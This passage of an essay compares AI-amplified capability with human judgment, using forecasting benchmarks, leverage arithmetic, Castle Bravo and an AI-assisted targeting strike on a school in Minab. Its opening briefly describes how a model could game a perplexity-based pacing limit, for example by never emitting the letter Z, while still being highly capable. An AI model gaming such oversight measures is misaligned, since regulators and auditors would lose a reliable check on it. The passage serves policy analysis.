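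Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but a flawed limit may still be better than none. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reach that conclusion in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their example of cheating is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z. They expect competent auditors to catch obvious tricks like this one, though not every subtle one. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so that a thief could steal them or a company that broke the agreement could leap ahead. They still argue that a delay does net harm only if the harm from the later leap outweighs the benefit of the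 extra time, and that a first standard would give everyone something to improve. They would like the standard to restrict research on training methods too.

None of these measures tests the judgment of the people who use AI. A minister with an obedient, well-monitored system that passed all of Kaplan's tests could still dry up forty wells. A limit on AI gives her government time to improve its decisions, but the government may not use that time.

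### Whether the tools would reach the right people

The rash minister is unlikely to open a program that lists the flaws in her plan, and the callous one might use the forecasting tool to find out which villages will complain. Even a willing user may get little from a forecast alone. According to *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, forecasting is good for testing ideas that people already have, but decision-makers change course when they help to build the model themselves. Japan's mock cabinet of 1941 partly fits this claim. The real ministers took no part in the exercise, but they also had strong motives to ignore its result.

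Forethought suggests building trust in the tools and preparing important institutions to adopt them early. Making some uses compulsory is a better answer. For example, a bank financing a canal could require a groundwater forecast from one of these tools before it pays, and affected villages could run the same tool and take the result to court.

Coordination tools could change the incentives. Two governments may both prefer to slow down, yet keep racing because neither can check what the other is doing. An AI inspector that reported only violations could make an agreement possible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that better coordination can also help a small clique take and hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others by making their threats credible.

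A harder problem is that any underlying model good enough to forecast the wells is probably good enough to speed up the canal, and companies earn more from the canal. Training also works best where a computer can check the answer, which favours engineering over judgment. Developers can still train models to forecast, because the outcomes eventually become known, but they have no comparable way to score moral reflection.

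Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that some applications, such as negotiating tools, contribute little to general AI progress. For the others, it proposes weighing the benefit of having the tool early against the preparation time lost if AI as a whole arrives sooner. It concedes that market forces may outweigh these efforts and recommends working on tools that markets neglect. This is a reasonable case for particular tools, but it does not show that judgment will improve faster than capability overall. A limit on general models would also delay the tools that depend on them. Developers could still improve tools built on existing models during a pause, which is the best reason to pursue a pause and these tools together.

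### Whose judgment, and whose idea of wisdom

An adviser that is usually right may leave its user with little to decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a dispute among AI companies over how far this should go. Amodei has said that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Those who agree with him cite driverless cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, have publicly opposed handing society's decisions to machines. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and Anthropic says it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

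The comparison with cars works for decisions that people make millions of times and whose bad outcomes everyone recognises. A country builds such a canal once, and its citizens will disagree about whether it was a success, so no record could show that the adviser decides better than the minister. If every ministry used the same model, they would all share its mistakes. A designer could require the minister to enter her own estimate before seeing the tool's, or to set the assumptions of the groundwater model herself. Experiments on AI advice can show whether such designs protect people's judgment, but tools built this way would also have to compete with assistants that simply answer the question.

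Someone must also decide what counts as a wise decision. Forethought aims to help people make decisions they would endorse, which avoids letting a company or government define wisdom for everyone. But the callous minister would endorse her canal however long she reflected. Much of what she needs to know is factual, such as whether the wells will fail or whether the contractors' figures match the river gauges, and a tool can be right or wrong about these whatever she wants. Community Notes offers a partial model for disputed questions, since it relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, not on a central judge of the truth. A similar tool for the canal would still need a rule about who takes part, and the result would depend on whether the villages were included.

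Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also fear that people could use commitment tools to lock in a choice before they are wise enough to make it. The minister and the villages might sign a river treaty that an AI system enforces permanently, then learn ten years later that they had misunderstood the groundwater.

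## How leverage turns ordinary errors into disasters

The gap argument depends on the claim that a bad decision does more harm when a more capable person makes it. Part of this is simple counting. Suppose the water minister's officials get one large project in a hundred badly wrong and approve ten a year. The chance of at least one bad mistake in a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

If officials approve ten projects a year and make an error on one project in a hundred, their chance of making at least one error in a year is about 9.6 per cent. If AI lets them approve a hundred projects a year, that chance rises to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. An AI adviser that halved the error rate would lower it only to 39 per cent. To get back to 9.6 per cent, the officials would have to cut their errors to one project in a thousand.

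AI may also make each project bigger. If $N$ is the number of decisions a year, $p$ the chance that one of them is badly wrong and $D$ the harm that a bad one does, the expected harm in a year is

$$H = N\,p\,D.$$

If AI multiplies the number of decisions ($N$) by ten and their size ($D$) by three, harm stays level only if the error rate ($p$) falls thirtyfold. Under this break-even rule, the error rate must fall by the same factor that $N \times D$ rises.

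American drivers did not meet the rule. Deaths per mile fell about 22-fold between 1921 and 2014, which is one of Pinker's examples of progress, but Americans drove about 55 times as far, so yearly deaths rose from roughly 13,000 to roughly 33,000. The population about tripled, so each person's risk fell slightly. Airlines did much better than the rule requires. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying was one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement, while passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold. This improvement took half a century, during which investigators studied almost every crash and regulators could ground every aircraft of a faulty type.

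The break-even rule leaves out benefits, and Americans got 55 times as much travel along with the extra deaths. If the minister's projects do more good than harm on average, ten times as many projects do ten times as much net good. Scaling up makes a good policy bad only under further conditions, such as harm growing faster than benefit, as Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than helping would suggest, or one failure ending the whole series. Suppose each project carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss the country could never recover from. With ten projects a year, the country would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a decade without such a loss. With a hundred a year, its chance would be 37 per cent.

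### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 that far exceeded its predicted yield, is the standard example of one wrong assumption at enormous scale. The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits when a neutron hits it and releases tritium, a still heavier hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to add almost nothing. But the explosion produced very fast neutrons, and these break up lithium-7 too:

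$${}^{7}\text{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{4}\text{He} + {}^{3}\text{H} + n.$$

The extra tritium fueled the explosion. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers had predicted 5 or 6 megatons and got 15, an error of about 2.5 times. The same proportional error on a bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, about 15 kilotons, would have added 22 kilotons, but on Bravo it added 9 megatons, about six hundred times the Hiroshima bomb's entire yield.

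*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a US government report on the fallout, complicates this account. It describes how the bomb's designers at Los Alamos had calculated before the test that the yield could reach 15 megatons. On 18 February they sent this figure to the scientists running the test, as a limit that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the test's scientific group, had already ordered aircraft in December 1953 to keep a distance that allowed for an even larger explosion, and this order may have saved lives.

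Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on the size of the bomb. A 7-megaton test that April sent a cloud to 94,000 feet, and within ten minutes it was 45 miles wide. Bravo's fallout was worse because the bomb stood on a coral reef, which filled the cloud with heavy debris that soon fell to earth.

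The wind forecast was off by about ten degrees, which was within the normal margin but in an unlucky direction. A ten-degree error moves the centre of a cloud by about 17 miles over the hundred miles or so to Rongelap, an inhabited atoll. That would hardly have mattered with a small bomb, whose heaviest fallout lands close by.

Past experience was also misleading. Before the first test on this scale, in 1952, planners moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship, but then measured puzzlingly little fallout. In 1954 they did not evacuate the islanders, and the Bravo test overexposed about 665 of them to radiation.

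Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Defense Department, so both had some reason to go easy on the planners. Even so, their account supports the argument about a gap between capability and judgment better than the familiar one, which blames the lithium mistake. If that mistake had caused the whole disaster, better nuclear physics would have prevented it. In their account, an ordinary error in a wind forecast helped contaminate people a hundred miles away because the bomb was so large.

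The same test series included an error in the other direction. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation CASTLE* (1981) lists a yield of 110 kilotons for the Koon test, about a tenth of what its designers had hoped for. The failure cost them money and led them to cancel a later test, but it did not contaminate an atoll.

### Borrowed money

Investors can calculate what scale does to a mistake. Suppose an investment returns $\mu$ a year more than it costs to borrow, with volatility $\sigma$, the typical size of its yearly swings. An investor who borrows so as to hold $f$ times her own money in it will see her wealth grow, over the long run, at the rate

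$$g = f\mu - \frac{f^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The gain rises in proportion to $f$, but the penalty rises in proportion to $f^2$. The penalty exists because losses leave her with less money to recover with. After losing half, she has to double what remains to break even. Growth is fastest at $f = \mu/\sigma^2$, a result that comes from the 1956 work of John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs.

An investor believes that an asset with a volatility of 20 per cent will return 8 per cent a year. Her best leverage is $0.08/0.04 = 2$, so she borrows as much as she owns and expects her wealth to grow by 8 per cent a year instead of 6. If the true return is only 3 per cent, her wealth would have grown by 1 per cent a year without the loan, but with it her wealth shrinks by 2 per cent a year. After 35 years, the same mistake about the return would leave her with about 40 per cent more than she started with if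 she had not borrowed, and about half of what she started with if she had.

In this formula, someone who takes as much leverage as her estimate justifies will lose money in the long run if that estimate is more than twice the true value. If she takes half as much leverage, she gives up only a quarter of the growth when her estimate is right, and her money still grows unless the estimate is more than four times the true value. The safe amount of leverage therefore depends on how well people know the limits of their estimates, and powerful people may be more overconfident than most.

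A real argument for borrowing is that, among thousands of investors like her with independent luck, it doubles the average rate of gain, because a few become very rich even though the typical one gets poorer. A society with many separate ventures might accept that, but a country with one river gets only one of the outcomes.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was mistaken about volatility. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund bought bonds that looked slightly cheap, sold similar ones that looked slightly expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. Each trade earned very little, so the fund borrowed heavily to multiply the profit. In 1995 and 1996 investors made more than 40 per cent a year after fees. At the start of 1998 it held about $125 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of capital, a ratio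 of roughly 25 to 1, so a 4 per cent fall in the assets would have wiped out its capital.

Invented but plausible numbers show why such a fund is fragile. At 25-fold leverage, a trade that returns 1 percentage point above the cost of borrowing, with 2 per cent volatility, makes capital grow by 12.5 per cent a year. If volatility turns out to be 4 per cent, capital shrinks by 25 per cent a year instead. Without leverage, the same rise in volatility would lower growth only from 0.98 to 0.92 per cent.

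On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors bought the safest bonds, and the price gaps that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had expected to narrow widened together. The fund lost $553 million on 21 August alone and 44 per cent of its capital over the month. Other firms had copied its trades and were trying to sell the same bonds. On 23 September fourteen banks brought together by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund.

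The partners were mostly right about the prices. The gaps narrowed again, and the banks got their money back with a small profit. With little debt, the fund would have had a bad autumn and recovered. But at the end of 1997 the partners had raised its leverage by about half by returning $2.7 billion to outside investors and keeping the trades. They had good reason to be careful, because their own money was at risk and they lost about $1.9 billion of it, so the incentives view explains this case less well than it explains leaded petrol.

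### Choosing the best of many

A careful investor can expect a return of 8 per cent when the true figure is 3, just by comparing several investments and picking the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose this way overestimate the value of their choice on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, is short. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ her unbiased estimate of it. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Then

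$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last term is the error in a single unbiased estimate, so it averages zero. The expected overrating of her choice is therefore at least zero, and in practice it is nearly always positive.

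How much she overrates the best-looking option depends on how many she compares. If all of them are equally good and her errors follow a bell curve, she overrates the best-looking of three by 0.85 standard errors on average. A standard error is the typical size of the mistake in one estimate. Suppose three funds each truly return 3 per cent with 20 per cent volatility. Ten years of results leave a standard error of $20/\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3 points, so the best-looking fund will appear to return about 8.4 per cent on average. The investor may then borrow to invest in that fund because of its apparent return.

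AI makes it easy to compare many options. Without it, the minister's engineers might have surveyed three canal routes. Her AI system compares two hundred, which raises the expected overrating of the winning route from 0.85 to about 2.7 standard errors. If the routes are equally good and a cost estimate is typically off by 100 million, she should expect the winning route to cost 275 million more than its estimate, compared with 85 million more if she had chosen from only three.

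The worst case is when all the routes are equally good. More often, some routes really are better, and a wider search finds them. The table shows the result, in standard errors, if the true quality of the routes varies as much as the errors in the estimates.

| Options compared | Overrating of the pick if all options are equally good | True gain over an average option if they differ |
|---|---|---|
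| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

When canal routes differ in true value, a minister who compares more of them tends to pick a better one, but she also overrates it more, by exactly as much as it beats the average. Comparing a million routes is therefore still worthwhile, which is a strong defence of amplified search, provided she does not budget for the half of the estimated gain that isn't real. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original paper's estimates of this effect. With three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, she picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overrates her choice by an average of 0.54 standard errors, where the original paper had given 0.22.

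The defence fails if some options are much harder to judge than others. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that an uncertain option can rank above a better one because its estimate can be further off. Suppose the minister compares a hundred ordinary routes, with errors of size 1, and the best-looking one beats the average by about 1.8. Her AI then adds a hundred unusual routes, through tunnels and across lake beds, which are no better or worse on average but have errors of size 5. One of these will almost always look best, but it beats the average by only about 0.5, so doubling her options has made her choice worse.

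Occasional huge errors do even more damage. If a unit mix-up can make a route look a hundred times cheaper than it is, then the more routes the AI compares, the more likely it is to pick one with this error, and such a route is no better than average. If the estimates leave out a cost, such as harm to the villages' wells, a wide search will tend to find routes that are cheap because they drain the groundwater.

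Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, most of all where the errors are large. In the example, a minister who knew how unreliable the figures for the unusual routes were would discount them and choose an ordinary route. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior expectations and the error sizes, and that these are guesses for a kind of project nobody has built before.

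### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible.

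The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

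Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's model Claude, which worked with Maven, in this. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so every explanation of the strike comes from officials and others speaking to journalists. The most detailed is Bloomberg's, which Chennamkulath (2026) summarises in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. According to officials familiar with the inquiry, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images taken years earlier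 showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed, but nobody updated the main targeting database. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times similarly described a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not share information.

Officials and journalists disagree about how much AI and speed contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. By September, the inquiry's reported findings included compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) added cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence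 that its software was at fault.

Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was because failures going back years needed further investigation. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November.

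These accounts of the cause are compatible. An outdated database entry is an ordinary error that could have led to the same strike in a slower war. In 1988, with no AI to speed them up, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Speed and AI added to the harm in Minab only if a slower review would have caught the mistake. According to Semafor, reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the entry. But if some analysts had already noticed the school, a reviewer with a few more hours might have found their observations.

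Whichever account is right, preparing more targets produces more mistakes, even at a constant error rate. If planners misidentify one target in a thousand, they make a mistake about every ten days when they prepare a hundred targets a day, and about once a day when they prepare a thousand. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to check each target, and he expects mistakes as a result. If he is right, the error rate also rises as the pace increases.

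Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those rates would violate the break-even rule by a wide margin, but the figures are old, and none of the reports attributes the strike to software misreading an image.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error, but that it matters more whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Armed forces that do not check cannot know whether their tools raise or lower $p$. Lewis also said that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

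### When corrections grow too

AI can also multiply the effect of a correction. After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Correcting one entry in a shared database keeps a school off every later target list.

Some automatic systems lower error rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that cars with collision warning and automatic braking hit the car in front about half as often as the same models without them. At that rate, twice as much driving would lead to about the same number of these crashes, but ten times as much would lead to about five times as many.

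The rule needs one more term to allow for repair. If people catch or undo a share $c$ of the harm, the expected harm in a year becomes

$$H = N\,p\,D\,(1 - c).$$

Raising $c$, the share of errors caught, from 50 to 95 per cent cuts the harm tenfold, so ten times as many projects can run with the same total harm even if no one's judgment improves. But $c$ tends to fall when $N$, the number of projects, rises and the number of checkers does not. If the minister's reviewers have a hundred hours a month, they can spend ten hours on each of ten plans, but only one hour on each of a hundred.

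AI reviewers could keep up, provided they don't make the same mistakes as the planners. An independent reviewer that catches nine errors in ten cuts the harm to a tenth, but one that relies on the same outdated database as the planner will approve the same wrong target. According to the published accounts, an AI check in Minab would have helped only if it had compared the database entry with recent images or found the analysts' observations.

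Shared mistakes also make many simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose a hundred provinces each plan a canal, and each plan has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error that makes the canal fail. If the errors are independent, at least one canal will probably fail, but the chance that more than five fail is about one in 2,000. If every province relies on the same AI model and the same assumption about groundwater, the chance of any failure drops to 1 per cent, but if the assumption is wrong, all hundred canals fail. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. A country that can send water tankers to five provinces, but not to a hundred, is safer with independent mistakes.

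One repair to a shared model fixes every copy, just as one design change can fix a fleet of identical aircraft. This helps if someone finds the fault before most of the canals are built. Airlines usually learned of a design fault from one or two crashes, and could then change hundreds of other aircraft before they failed. If AI lets all hundred provinces build at the same time, none of them can learn from an earlier canal's failure.

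Leverage therefore does the most good where failures are small, quick to show and reversible, as with software that engineers can restore to yesterday's version. It is most dangerous where one decision commits everything at once, because $c$ is then close to zero and the outcome depends on getting that decision right. The minister can avoid the second situation by running a trial season at low flow, which gives up some of the speed she gained from AI but keeps the damage from an error about the groundwater small enough to undo.

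## Whether AI gives decision-makers better foresight

A water minister could learn how her canal affects the wells by running it for a trial season. A good enough forecast would let her know sooner. One version of the gap argument holds that she won't get one, because AI increases what people can do but not what they can foresee. Researchers can now test that claim by comparing AI systems' predictions of world events with what happens.

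### How researchers score a forecast

Researchers ask a question that will have a definite answer by a set date, collect probabilities, and wait for the outcome. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

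Just before the American elections of November 2026, forecasters at the company Good Judgment gave Josh Turek, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Iowa, a 52 per cent chance. Prices on Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, implied 43 per cent. Turek won, so the two scores were

$$(1-0.52)^2 \approx 0.230 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-0.43)^2 \approx 0.325.$$

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that the superforecasters averaged 0.086 over 16 races and the market averaged 0.101, where lower is better. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Ohio and Michigan, and both did, so a single national swing may explain much of the lead. A fair test needs hundreds of unrelated questions.

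Good Judgment grew out of a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies began funding in 2011. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues picked the most accurate 2 per cent or so of several thousand volunteers, called them superforecasters, and found that they stayed accurate in later years. Researchers have since used superforecasters as the human standard for judging AI forecasts.

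### The parity claim

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates the *dataset questions* from published series such as share prices and conflict records. The *market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system then became the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines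 the forecasts of several models.

Significance tests show that if the AI systems and the superforecasters were equally good, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one would be 41 per cent for Cassi, about 15 per cent for xAI's two entries and 14 per cent for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to rule out equality, but they do not prove it either. The institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment for comparing them with newer AI predictions gets less reliable over time.

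Superforecasters had not expected AI to catch up so soon. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many superforecasters also said beating their score would not mean much.

### Old answers and copied prices

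Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied to the parity claim a week later with three specific objections, though the company sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. First, the human scores come from one session in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise. Second, some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Third, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

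An AI that copies a market price is copying a forecast made by many people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says that comparing an AI with a human crowd is circular if the AI can look up the crowd's answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured how much copying helps. ForecastBench now reports scores on a 0-to-100 index, on which always answering 50 per cent earns 50. In August, an entrant that submitted the market price unchanged would have scored about 71 on market questions. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so almost all their apparent skill came from the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given.

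The superforecasters had also seen the market prices. They scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, and these were the only two entries with reasonable evidence of adding something to the market. Copying therefore explains most of the leaderboard but not the result at the top. That result fits an earlier one from the investment firm Bridgewater. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that their system was slightly less accurate than heavily traded markets, but that averaging its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than the market alone.

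The company Metaculus runs a contest that avoids both problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on its site, answer new questions each season. They can talk to one another, and the AI bots cannot see their answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to what actually happened divided by the probability the professionals gave it, so zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores, and the last column of the table converts them into something easier to picture.

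| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Chance bots gave the true outcome when professionals gave it 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Professional forecasters still led the bots in the summer of 2026, but by so little that chance could easily account for it ($p = 0.935$). The best four professionals each beat every bot. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals led by a large margin, but they no longer do. Professionals may now consult AI themselves, so the human side of the comparison is also changing.

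The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on political and social questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open tournament (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), though by then he was also working with an AI forecasting company. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint about old data, but it had apparently published no results by early December. Even without them, the Metaculus scores are strong evidence that AI is about as good as excellent human forecasters on questions of this kind.

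### People who forecast with an AI assistant

A decision-maker would ask an AI for advice rather than hand over the decision, and a good adviser does not guarantee a good forecast. In the best-known trial, which used a model from 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some of 991 people an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo. Their forecasts were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those of people with a weaker model that offered no forecasting help. A second assistant, told to be overconfident, also helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the trial does not show why. People may have benefited from the assistants' arguments, or just from having something to test their own thinking against.

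A newer pilot, Ming's (2026) *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, found much more uneven effects. It put 78 people in teams of three, gave some teams an AI model, and had everyone forecast live Polymarket questions. The analysis excludes one person without AI whose recorded score was out of range. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, where lower is better, and the models alone averaged 0.055.

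Ming then sorted the 42 people with AI by how they had used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104, better than people alone but worse than the models. The nine who questioned the model and worked through the problem with it scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035. The other nine, who used it to check a guess they had already made, scored 0.317, worse than answering 50 per cent to every question. The average across all 42 was about 0.136, so access to models that forecast far better than they did improved these people's forecasts by less than a tenth.

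Each group had only nine people, and Ming assigned them afterwards, so the style of use may not have caused the difference. The people who did best also scored higher on intellectual humility and curiosity. The result is still a warning about the minister, who has usually decided on her canal before she consults the AI. In another experiment, executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts of a share price than those who talked to colleagues.

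*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but damaged the wisdom of the crowd, which depends on people making different mistakes. Even with an accurate forecast, people still have to judge how to act on it, as a baker must when deciding how many loaves to bake. The paper mentions a bakery where AI improved forecasts of the next day's sales and cut waste, but total sales fell.

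### Rare disasters barely affect the score

Catastrophes are rare, and the Brier score is almost blind to mistakes about rare events. If an event has a true probability $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose the canal has a 1 per cent chance of permanently ruining the region's groundwater and the minister's AI puts it at 0.1 per cent. This tenfold error worsens the AI's expected score by $(0.009)^2$, or about 0.00008. The statistical uncertainty around the Cassi system's lead over the market price is more than four hundred times that large. Two systems could therefore tie on ForecastBench even if one understated every such danger tenfold.

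Suppose a minister is deciding whether to build a canal worth 25 that could ruin the groundwater, a loss of 10,000. If the true chance of ruin is 1%, the expected loss is 100 and she should not build. But if an AI tells her the chance is 0.1%, she calculates an expected loss of 10 and builds.

### Forecasts about what a decision will do

A minister needs to know what will happen if she acts, but most benchmark questions are not conditional on a decision. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander talked to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

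Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all decades are dry. Ministers build canals in 80 per cent of dry decades and 20 per cent of wet ones. Wells fail in 60 per cent of dry decades and 10 per cent of wet ones, whether or not there is a canal. Then

$$P(\text{wells fail} \mid \text{canal}) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 50\%,$$

and the same sum for decades without a canal gives 20 per cent. Both figures are correct, and the canal does no harm at all. With the dry and wet decades reversed in the minister's habits, the same arithmetic would make a harmful canal look safe. She needs a causal forecast, and nobody can score one against a single history, because the country either builds the canal or doesn't.

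Randomised trials avoid this problem because they compare people who received a policy with similar people who did not. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of recent economics trials and asked them to predict the results. The test used only trials whose findings came out after each model's training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations. For a policy meant to raise the share of households that pay their water bills from a base of one half, that is less than 3 percentage points. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The model also gave wider ranges for results that turned out to be harder to predict.

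This is the best evidence so far that AI can foresee the effects of policies. Vivalt did not test human forecasters on the same questions, but a minister often has no trial to consult, and the model's forecast would be better than none. The results are weaker evidence that AI can foresee dangerous surprises. A few papers with unexpected findings accounted for most of the error. Few of the trials found harm, so the study barely tested whether the models could predict it. The models were also asked only about outcomes that the economists had planned to measure, so if the economists running a canal trial had not thought of the wells, no question would have mentioned them.

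### Looking further ahead

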